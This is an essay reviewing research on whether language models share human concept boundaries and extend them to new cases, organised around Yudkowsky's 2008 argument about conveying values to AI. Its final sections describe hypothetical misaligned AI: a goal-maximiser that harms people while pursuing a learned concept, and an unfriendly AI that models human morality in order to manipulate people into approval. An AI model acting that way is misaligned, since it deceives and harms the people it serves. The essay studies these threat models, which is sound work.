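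Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth regarded the overlap between human and AI concepts as the main obstacle. Yudkowsky doubted that current machine-learning methods could reliably direct an AI towards a human concept, even if the AI had a good enough match for it, and he guessed that most of their disagreement was about this. Wentworth answered that they probably didn't disagree much on this point, because he didn't expect those methods to do it either.

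## Do language models draw concept boundaries where people draw them?

Psychologists have measured human concepts since the 1970s, and researchers can now ask language models much the same questions. Three possible findings are easily confused. A model might organise objects internally as people do, with robins close to sparrows and far from lorries. It might agree with people about ordinary cases. It might also agree with them about borderline cases, and so draw a concept's boundary in the same place. There is good evidence that models agree with people about ordinary cases, mixed evidence that they organise objects as people do, and little evidence that they share people's concept boundaries, which were the subject of the 2008 argument.

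### How to measure a concept

Most of the evidence comes from four methods that psychologists developed for people.

| Method | A typical question | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | Which of these three objects is least like the other two? | Which things people find similar |
| Category membership | Is a Band-Aid clothing? | Where a category ends |
| Typicality rating | How good an example of a bird is a robin? | Which members are central |
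| Feature norms | How much do you experience a flower by smelling it? | What people associate with a concept |

("Norms" here are large published sets of people's answers.)

The odd-one-out question doesn't mention a category or a feature, but each third object changes how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and some milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead. Researchers then give each object a score on several dozen dimensions and adjust the scores until they predict people's choices. The researchers don't specify what the dimensions should be, yet many turn out to be easy to name, such as "food-related" or "red".

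People also disagree with one another, which limits how well anything can predict their answers. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. For odd-one-out choices it is about 67%, while guessing gets 33%. A predictor that picks the same object as a person 60% of the time therefore achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

### Similar maps of the same objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked each of two models 4.7 million odd-one-out questions about 1,854 everyday objects. GPT-3.5 read a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures. More than 12,000 people had answered the same questions online. The researchers summarised each set of answers with 66 dimensions.

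They then tested whether these dimensions could be used to sort objects into familiar categories, which had not been mentioned in the questions. They assigned each object to the category whose average member it most resembled. With 18 categories, this was correct for 87.1% of objects using the human dimensions, 83.4% using GPT-3.5's and 78.3% using Gemini's, compared with about 10% for guessing.

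The dimensions matched less closely. Each model had 66, of which 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human one. People had dimensions for red, white and spherical things, but GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape. The models divided food more finely than people did, with a separate dimension for vegetables. They also relied on fewer dimensions per object. Three to eight were enough to account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's choices, compared with seven to thirteen for people's.

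In this study, the 66 dimensions predicted Gemini's choices at 85.9% of the noise ceiling, a ceiling set by how consistent Gemini's own choices were. The figure shows that Gemini's answers have a simple structure, but it does not measure whether people would have answered the same way.

Both models are now old. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4, but on only 2,171 questions, and still found notable differences from people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of a larger open model, Llama 3 70B, to predict people's odd-one-out choices, and its accuracy was also below the noise ceiling.

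In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic studies of categorization that Eleanor Rosch, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published in the 1970s. They looked at the items' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words internally, rather than asking models about the items. The study covered more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion weights.

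A standard algorithm sorted the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. The researchers scored how well the two groupings matched, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning identical groups. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter the network and 0.55 for each network's best internal layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60. Word2Vec, a 2013 model that learns from which words appear near each other, did about as well as modern models. So a simple model can recover the broad categories if it has plenty of text.

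The models matched people less well on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a bat, so the embedding of "robin" should be closer than that of "bat" to the embedding of "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best also tended to match the typicality ratings less well.

Shani and colleagues overstate this result by calling it agreement on category "boundaries" without agreement on what lies inside them. Their algorithm puts every item in exactly one group, so it can show that a model separates clothing from furniture, but not whether the model would count a Band-Aid as clothing. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people how certain they were about such cases, but the grouping test doesn't use those answers.

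The low typicality scores may also understate what the models know, because they come from embeddings rather than from the models' answers. Du and colleagues compared the two methods on 48 objects. When they asked Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures as well as text, to judge similarity, its answers correlated with people's at 0.70. Similarities taken from its internal features correlated at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49.

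The test method can also change the result. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three methods for people and for models. Similarities calculated from a model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in those calculated from people's lists. When the model rated the similarity of pairs of objects directly, its ratings accounted for only 32%. People's answers gave much the same structure with all three methods. The result predates current models, but it is a reason not to assume that one test reveals a single internal organisation of a model's concepts.

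Researchers have also found this kind of structure for moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work showing that a simple formula can be used to identify moral categories from activity in a network's middle layers. It also cites evidence that models' judgments about specific cases sometimes contradict the principles they state. A network can therefore contain moral information without using it consistently.

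Organising objects the way people do makes a human concept easier to learn, but even an exact match wouldn't fix where the concept ends. Two people can agree that a smiling statue is more like a smiling woman than a boat is, and still disagree about whether the statue's expression counts as a smile.

### Verdicts on ordinary cases

When asked directly, models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features with two sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not directly concern the senses. Six concerned senses such as smell, and five concerned actions with particular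 body parts.

For all seven non-sensory features, the researchers found no sign that GPT-4 agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The same was true for four of the six sensory features but only two of the five bodily ones. The other three models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on every sensory and bodily feature.

GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, was trained on images, which may explain part of its advantage. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation between model and human ratings of how easily a word can be pictured rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved most on features that people associate with vision. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the pattern was weaker when the researchers compared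 Gemini with PaLM.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which partly replaces these results, gave 21 models, including frontier ones, a task in which people list the properties that come to mind for a word. The models consistently differed from people by a large margin in how much they tied abstract concepts to bodily, emotional and social experience. So newer models have not closed the gap, at least when nobody tells them which property to consider. The study also found internal features for such experience in Google's Gemma models, which suggests that those models have some of this information even if their lists don't reflect it.

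Newer work also qualifies the finding that models miss typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for a single example of various categories and compared their answers with the first ones American students gave around 2004. For a tree, 95% of models said "oak", as did 31% of the students. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The tasks differed, since the students went on to list more examples. Still, 92% of the models' answers were ones that some student had given. These models can name a typical tree when asked, whatever their embeddings look like, but nearly all of them name the same one.

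Language models do worse at judging which events are typical. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested 28 combinations of model and prompt and scored their agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode on, scored above 0.4 on both of the study's measures, at 0.43 and 0.51. Models may do worse here because people rarely write down what usually happens, so text contains less evidence about it.

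Everyday moral judgments are closer to the concepts that worried Yudkowsky, and language models' predictions of these judgments agree strongly with people's. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios, and its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the average human ratings. A few years earlier, researchers were still training models specially for such tasks, including Delphi, which learned from 1.75 million human moral judgments, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A smaller comparison, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), also found agreement on 30 known moral scenarios, though slight changes in wording weakened the agreement.

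GPT-4.5 was asked to predict an average, and Xu and colleagues likewise asked models how exciting "human beings think each word is". Someone can predict other people's verdicts very well while judging by different standards herself, as an atheist can predict what a priest will say about a marriage. These scores are therefore good evidence that models know how people apply "rude" or "inappropriate", but weaker evidence that a model will apply the words the same way when nobody mentions what people think.

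Models may also reach the same verdicts as people but weigh the reasons differently. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that morality rests on several separate concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. In earlier work, by contrast, larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely than smaller ones did. Kirgis's result makes it unsafe to assume that more capable models will have moral priorities closer to the general public's.

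*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) raises the same problem with a non-moral example. People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. A model that gives the same two verdicts might represent lions as people do, or it might have learned which sentence people tend to write. These two possibilities could lead to different answers about an animal that nobody has described.

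### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam tells us so much about a student because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Their term "keystone" means a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept.

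A model could misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, and so answer the keystone questions correctly but go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after villages that were only façades. This is the underdetermination argument applied to exams instead of training, since many interpretations of a concept fit the correct answers. When we test a student, we can ignore most of those interpretations only because we know how people tend to go wrong.

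The researchers looked for such cases by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. About 40% of the examples the models wrote were wrong, and so were 40% of their attempts to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce words that rhymed, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

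Deciding whether an example fits a concept is the task closest to drawing a boundary. The models' reported failure rate on this task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. With two possible answers, that means they were wrong about 27.5% of the time, which is far from mastery but much better than a 55% error rate. Requiring the models to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made their later answers only slightly more reliable.

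The researchers also tested whether models applied concepts consistently. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had written fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. This suggests that a model's concepts need not be as unstable as GPT-4o's. But o3-mini did badly on another test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and then graded the answers. Its grades were wrong about a third of the time, although an error at any stage of the test counts as a failure.

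Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so it is hard to say how much of this is peculiar to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. But plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. For the psychology concepts, the models had to judge Reddit posts about whether someone was overreacting, and people who know what the sunk cost fallacy is might well disagree about those. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates probably don't describe current ones. The point about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates, because it requires only that models could go wrong in ways people don't.

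### Why the 2008 argument predicts agreement

Yudkowsky's argument implies that a trained system will agree with people about ordinary cases. The tank network passed its test on the held-back photographs, and all eight concepts in the smile example would get a perfect score on smiling women, boats and pebbles. A perfect score would therefore give no more reason than before to think the program had learned the right concept.

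Mancoridis and colleagues note that the same holds for exam scores. We can use a model's scores to draw conclusions about other tasks only if we assume that its remaining misunderstandings are like ours.

Language models differ from the tank network in a way that makes their agreement more informative. GPT-3.5 learned mainly by predicting text, and Du and colleagues then used what it had learned about tomatoes and tables in a quite different kind of task. If it had a bizarre concept of food, that would probably have shown somewhere in 4.7 million answers. So these results do rule out a great many concepts that would fit a few labelled photographs. They also count heavily against the idea that a network's concepts would be mostly alien, as Yudkowsky suspected of GPT-3. (The classic norms are weaker evidence, because models may have read some of them in training.)

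But the questions, though new to the models, were about familiar objects. Any concept that agrees with ours about ordinary objects would pass these tests, even if it differs from ours about molecular smiley-faces. Passing is therefore necessary for a model to have the intended concept, but it doesn't show where the model draws the boundary in unfamiliar cases, which is what the 2008 argument was about.

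### Cases near the line

Borderline cases are more informative than typical ones because rival concepts are more likely to disagree about them. Suppose one learner thinks clothing is whatever people wear for warmth or decency, and another thinks it is whatever they put on their bodies. Both will count a dress as clothing, but only the second will count a Band-Aid. People hesitate over borderline cases like this, whereas most would reject a molecular smiley-face at once. Even perfect agreement between a model and people on Band-Aids would therefore not show how the model would classify the smiley-face.

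The most direct measurement on recent models is of word senses. Dictionaries divide a word's meaning into senses, and WordNet, a database widely used in language research, makes very fine divisions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compared models with expert lexicographers who had chosen the right sense for words in 307 items. Agreement is again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

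| | Between two experts | Between an expert and a model |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet's fine senses | 0.600 | 0.551 |
| Similar senses merged | 0.805 | 0.812 |

On broad senses, the models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. On fine senses, the models did slightly worse, and the experts agreed with each other much less. GPT-5.5 had helped select the items, which might have favoured it, but versions of Claude and Gemini that had no part in the selection did just as well on the broad senses. The small shortfall on fine senses appears where the boundary between two nearby meanings is unclear, which is also where matching typical cases helps a model least.

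Emotion words show a similar pattern. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared models with people who had labelled texts using 28 categories, including "neutral". The correlation between models and people was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the model, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and at most 0.18 for realization. Models tended to do better on emotions that the wording makes obvious. A text expressing gratitude often contains some form of "thank you", whereas approval has no such marker and overlaps with admiration and agreement. A model that relies on obvious words can do well on clear cases without having found the concept's boundary.

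Moral questions on which people disagree give the clearest contrast with the 555 everyday scenarios. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas, each with a range of human verdicts and the reasons behind them. Models reproduced the human verdicts when people largely agreed, but the match worsened sharply as disagreement grew. The models' reasons also drew on a narrower set of values than people's did.

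Part of that drop could occur even if a model always gave the majority verdict. Such a model would disagree with one person in ten when people split 90 to 10, and with almost half of them when they split 55 to 45, so its match with the range of human verdicts would worsen as people became more divided. There is some evidence that models behave like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a comparison with the Moral Machine, a huge online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models had much the same overall preferences as people, but applied them almost without exception where people's choices were mixed. How well the models matched people also depended on the language of the question.

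A model like this turns a gradual change in human opinion into a sharp one, so someone who saw only its answers would not learn which cases people find difficult. Models may contain more information about the disagreement than their usual answers reveal. When Russo adjusted the models' outputs to reflect the values people had cited, the match with human verdicts improved by 64.3%, and the models drew on a wider range of values.

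## Do language models extend concepts to new cases as people would?

A model can agree with people about every familiar case and still go wrong on one unlike anything in its training text. In the comments where he criticised the arithmetic of the 2008 post, Alex Turner bet that the molecular smiley-face would not mislead a language model. He then tested this in the most direct way, by asking one, and reported that it answered as people do, that nobody wants to count such a thing as a smile.

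### The molecular smiley-face as a test

The model passed a test that half of the concepts fitting the five labels in the smile example failed. But the case was probably not new to it. Yudkowsky had been writing about tiny smiley-faces since 2006, the 2008 post gives the answer along with the example, and readers have discussed both online ever since. A model trained on much of the web may well have seen the question and its answer, a problem researchers call contamination. If so, the model may still understand the concept, but its correct answer is not good evidence that it does.

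Someone who sides with Turner could reply that such extensive contamination is good news. Philosophers, judges, novelists and AI researchers have written about an enormous number of strange cases, so fewer cases are new to a language model than to Yudkowsky's imagined AI. Text also helps with cases it doesn't mention, because people give reasons for their judgments. The obvious reason to reject the molecular smiley-face is that nobody is smiling. A model that has learned this reason can also reject a grin painted on a balloon, even if nobody has written about one.

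This reply weakens the 2008 argument, since a system that rarely meets a new case has fewer chances to go wrong. But it gives no reason to expect the system to answer well when new technology creates a case nobody has imagined.

Any test of this kind is also limited to cases that somebody has thought of. The best a tester can do is find cases that she knows about and the model does not. She has to know what people would say about them so that she can compare the model's answers with theirs. And the concept should be one whose boundary depends on human values, because a model might extend "boat" very well and "good" very badly. Existing experiments usually meet one or two of these conditions.

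### A model that stops in 1990

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, suggested a way to find such cases in a 2023 online exchange. A critic had asked him to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but AI models would still be unable to do by about 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text up to 1990, or removing everything written by people concerned with AI risk, and then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. The statistician I. J. Good had described such machines in 1965, so a model trained only on text up to 1990 could still interpret the question.

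Soares and his colleagues favour an indirect sort of answer. The makers would direct the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, and would not list good outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky calls his version "coherent extrapolated volition". Soares did not expect the model to arrive at this sort of answer, and a model that did could not have copied it from Yudkowsky.

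The proposal deals well with contamination, but the test is very hard. Hardly anyone alive in 1990 would have given that answer, so a model that failed to give it might still extend concepts as well as most people do. Soares called it only "tangentially" a test of the relevant ability, because an indirect answer contains very little of what is worth wanting. He thought success would show that an AI could have fairly deep and novel thoughts on the subject.

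Nobody seems to have run the test. Researchers have built date-limited models, which are trained only on text published before some cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of them, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several more. The cutoffs they list run from 1875 to 1963 and from 1999 to 2024, with none in between. The nearest to Soares's date is the 1999 model in the ChronoGPT series, which was built to test forecasts without using later data. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 onwards have only 4 billion weights, which is probably too few for the philosophy Soares had in mind.

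*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that telling a current model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1990, does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

### What date-limited models have shown

Talkie, one of the largest date-limited models, has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also tested a series of date-limited models on a task from well after the cutoff, writing Python programs. The models saw a few example programs and then had 100 attempts at each new problem.

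They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting success, the model started with a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions. The decoder is a real but very small extension to something nobody had described before 1931, and human values play no part in whether a program works.

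To find out whether a model extends a word as people would, researchers have to compare it with people who have the same information. In 1930, for example, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. A user quoted in an online discussion called *Talkie* asked the model what the future held for computers, and it predicted steady office work from ten until six. When the user asked about digital computers, the model described them as people who calculate with their fingers alone. That is wrong by today's standards, but "digit" also means finger, and an educated person in 1930 might have made the same guess.

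Some information from after the cutoffs also gets into the models' training data. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues questioned the conversational version about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and by a lenient standard its answers showed knowledge of 0.9% of them, compared with 53.3% of 719 earlier events. The training data for their own model, TypewriterLM, is supposed to stop in 1913, but the model had learned something about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a volume that passed their filter because it was recorded under the year its series began.

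Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts because a moral attitude has no date attached. Talkie's makers also used two recent Claude models to train it in conversation, one to grade its answers and the other as a partner in practice chats. They accept that this kind of training makes its behaviour less true to its period. If Talkie gave a modern-sounding verdict on a later practice, it would be hard to tell whether it had extended the values of 1930 or picked up ours.

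Yakura and colleagues found that contact with Talkie, a model from 1930, weakened people's belief that morality has declined since then. For the study, they asked Talkie and GPT-5.5 for moral judgments on twelve practices, including contraception, interracial marriage, the death penalty and paid work by married women. The two models took opposite sides on ten.

That figure exaggerates how far apart the models are in general. The researchers picked contested questions, some of them because public opinion had moved a great deal. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a position in 94 of its first 300 answers, until the researchers allowed it only two kinds of verdict. Nor is Talkie a precise record of its own period. Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority in the earliest available poll on five of them. (Those polls are all later than the model's training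 text, some by more than thirty years, so opinion may have shifted in the meantime.)

Still, this is good evidence that a model's concept of "good" depends on who wrote its training text. Models seem to learn even value-dependent categories from text, but a model trained in 1930 would have drawn many of their boundaries in places most people now think are wrong.

The experiment did not test how Talkie extends a concept to new cases. Yakura and colleagues wanted questions that made sense in both periods, so they dropped or reworked any that depended on something a model from before 1930 could not know. Testing the 2008 argument would require the kind of questions they excluded. A researcher could describe to Talkie, in the language of its time, a machine that keeps a body breathing after the brain has died, and ask whether switching it off would be murder. She could then compare its answer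 with early court rulings and with what people told pollsters when they first faced the question. None of these studies did this, although the model and many of the historical records already exist.

*Wieszcz-XIX* cites work showing that language models do worse on text written after their training, that making them larger does not fix this on its own, and that further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss. Some of that loss must come from new names and events, so it is a poor measure of how well models extend concepts.

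### The same dilemma in different words

Rewording a case is much easier than finding a new one. If a model gives different verdicts on two descriptions of the same situation, we can't say how it would extend its concept to that situation, because its verdict depends on the wording.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published experiments of this kind in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Dolan (2025) describes four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to thirteen moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models' answers favored inaction more strongly than the people's did.

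In the second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers worded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to another. An earlier version of the research, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports that most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might advise a doctor against both continuing a treatment and stopping it. People's answers shifted somewhat with the wording, but did not lean towards "no" in this way. The third study, with 491 people and everyday quarrels adapted from Reddit, found the same difference between models and people.

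Many of these dilemmas came from earlier research or the web, so the models may have read some of them, but they still gave inconsistent answers. In the fourth study, a version of Llama 3.1 with only pretraining showed neither bias, while the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both, so the researchers suspect that chatbot training causes the biases.

Answer format can have a similar effect. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold.

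These results may mean that the models have no settled judgment about the dilemmas, or that they have one but yes-or-no questions are a bad way to measure it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 1.35 million answers from ten recent models on twenty established dilemmas. A model that keeps answering "no" might prefer that word or whichever option comes last. It might also favour or avoid the affirmative answer, whether the question is if it approves or if it opposes. Huang measured this last tendency by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varying their order.

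The scores below come from three of the models and run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no pull. A model that answered "no" to everything would score −1 in the first column.

| Model | Effect of reversing the question | Part due to the word "yes" | Part due to the first position | Pull of the affirmative answer with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
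| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 answers "no" to almost everything, and this bias comes almost entirely from the word itself and its place on the page. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looks consistent if a test only reverses the question, but it leans strongly towards the affirmative answer once the labels are neutral. This is the largest bias of that kind that Huang found. Letting models reason before they answered changed these biases but did not reliably remove them.

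Huang then had the models rate both courses of action in each dilemma on numerical scales instead of answering yes or no, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. Different wordings gave fairly similar results. The models also stated their decisions in their own words, and those decisions agreed closely with the ratings (the typical correlation was 0.87). So these models do seem to have reasonably steady judgments about the dilemmas, and much of the inconsistency that Cheung and her colleagues found may come from the way they asked. Their results are therefore less worrying as evidence about what models have learned, but they still matter in practice because developers often use models' yes-or-no verdicts to filter requests or grade other models.

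Another way to vary a case is to separate features that might otherwise go together. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used sentences whose moral content varied independently of their grammar. People's ratings of the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but models' ratings were linked. The error seems to lie mostly in the grammar ratings. For the three models with reported figures, the moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98 and had almost no relation to the actual grammar. A learner that had confused moral quality with good writing would have failed this test, much as the tank network failed on sunny days, but these models passed it, at least for moral judgment.

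A harder kind of rewording leaves out the feature that matters. *Value Generalisation 2* (2026), an essay on how AI might extend human values, adapts the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. The version given to Claude Fable 5 didn't mention a chicken. It said that Diogenes held a small, pale fellow by the neck and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. It also pointed out the resemblance to the old story and recommended using a chicken instead.

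This is one informal trial with no human comparison. The essay concedes that people given only those features would probably reach the same conclusion, and a commenter pointed out that the onlookers in the story can see the chicken, while the model gets only a few words. So the trial is weak evidence about the model's concept of a human being. It does show how much a verdict can depend on who describes the case. When a situation is really new, nobody yet knows which features matter, so a description may accidentally omit them. The essay argues that people are good at noticing when a description doesn't fit and asking for more details, and that current models are not. A proper test would give people and models the same incomplete descriptions and count how often each asked a question before answering.

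### When people have not decided

All of these tests rely on there being a human answer to match. There is one for the molecular smiley-face, which most people reject as soon as they hear of it, but there may be none yet for other new cases. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this feature of ordinary concepts in 1945. He imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. Our use of the word "cat" so far doesn't settle whether this creature is one, so we would have to decide.

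Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over shades they see all the time. "Cat" isn't vague in that way, but a discovery could make it so at any time. A stricter definition helps only with the possibilities its author foresaw.

If Waismann is right, the underdetermination argument also applies to people. Everything we have called a cat, or a murder, is consistent with more than one way of applying the word to new cases. New technology often forces us to choose between them by separating things that used to occur together, as life support did in the Schiavo case. When breathing, heartbeat and consciousness all ended at about the same time, nobody needed to know which of them "alive" depended on.

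A model can fail on new cases in two ways. It can misjudge a case that people would settle at once, which shows that it has learned a different concept from ours, or it can answer confidently where people are undecided. The second failure is harder to recognise because there is no agreed answer to compare the model's answer with. When Yakura and colleagues repeatedly sampled verdicts on euthanasia and on spanking children, the answers fell on both sides. This split may fairly reflect what people thought, though it looks like a fault if we expect a concept to have one boundary.

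"Extending a concept as people would" can mean predicting what people will say about a new case or extending the concept well. Researchers can test a prediction by recording the model's answer and then asking people. No similar test exists for extending a concept well, because nothing in a new moral case corrects a learner that gets it wrong. *Value Generalisation 2* adds that an AI whose only goal is to predict the world can drop the concept of a human being if another concept works better, whereas an AI with human values has to keep that concept or one that fills the same role.

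A model that predicts well may still extend concepts badly. In 1930, a model that predicted the majority view on married women's work would have given an answer that most people now reject. To give a better answer, it would have had to disagree with nearly everyone whose writing it learned from.

But a model that disagrees with people about a new case may have the wrong concept. In 1930, it would have been hard to tell a model with unusual moral insight from one that had learned an irrelevant feature of its training text, since most people would have found both models' verdicts strange. Each model's stated reasons might have helped people tell them apart, if people could follow those reasons and the verdicts were really based on them.

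One response is to have the model predict what people would conclude after learning more and thinking longer. Soares thinks some indirect approach of this kind is probably right, but he warns against relying on a model's picture of human thought instead of on careful people. Small errors in predicting how people would reflect could build up into large errors in the predicted conclusions.

Date-limited models could partly check this. Someone could ask a model trained only on text up to 1930 what people would think of interracial marriage after another ninety years of argument, and compare its forecast with what people think now. The comparison would be imperfect, because wars, migration and new laws also changed people's minds. A model might correctly predict where better reflection would lead and still be wrong about what people came to think.

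## Was the argument about understanding a concept or about pursuing it?

A model could predict people's verdicts perfectly, even on cases nobody has met before, and still pursue something else. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say the 2008 argument was about this gap between understanding and pursuit, so evidence about what language models understand cannot refute it. Critics answer that the post is plainly about how hard it is to convey a concept to a machine. The post contains passages that each side can quote in support of its reading.

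### Two passages in the post

Yudkowsky described the problem most directly near the end of the post, where he called it "one of communication". Novices, he wrote, think the difficulty is coercing an AI that would rather follow its own desires. He argued that people have to convey category boundaries, such as that of "good", which no training data can mark out completely. The tank story, the count of possible concepts and the Schiavo case all concern this problem. Readers who took the post to mean that machines would have trouble learning what we mean by "good" were following its wording closely.

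The passage about the perfect smile follows almost immediately. In it, the AI has exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile and still rips people's faces off. Defenders quote this to show that Yudkowsky never thought a correct concept would be enough, but it also fits the other reading. Hibbard wanted people to be happy and conveyed "smile" instead, so one could say he communicated the wrong concept.

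Yudkowsky could treat these as one problem because he assumed that the classifier would be connected to a maximiser, whose goal would be the boundary the classifier had learned. The machine might also learn very well what people mean by "smile", but nothing would connect that knowledge to its goal. So "communication" in the post most plausibly means getting a boundary into the part of the machine that sets its goal. Language models don't divide neatly into these two parts, and people who apply the post to them have to decide which claim they are testing.

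### What Legg expected a superintelligence to learn

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, drew the distinction in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal. But he thought intelligence requires being able to form reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not mistake smiley-faces for happy people, and would fill the world with them only if that was its goal.

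Legg pointed out that the tank network had learned from a small and biased set of pictures, whereas a superintelligence would have a vast range of information and would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He added that a machine could have good models of human ethics without adopting those ethics as its goal. He suspected that it would not be very hard to make the machine adopt them, because people could open up its "brain" and find the concepts there.

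Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He expected even an unfriendly AI to model very accurately how people reason about morality, because it would need to do so to manipulate us. This is the best evidence that he never expected powerful machines to be ignorant of human moral opinions, and it comes from the original discussion, long before the debate about GPT-4.

Yudkowsky did think that such an AI would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to reflect, because it wouldn't give them the chance. It would only need to work out what gets people to say yes, which includes bribes, cocaine and arguments with flaws they haven't noticed. He compared this to a locked safe that Bob believes contains a diamond. Predicting Bob requires knowing what he believes, but as long as he can't see inside the safe, it makes no difference whether the diamond is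 there.

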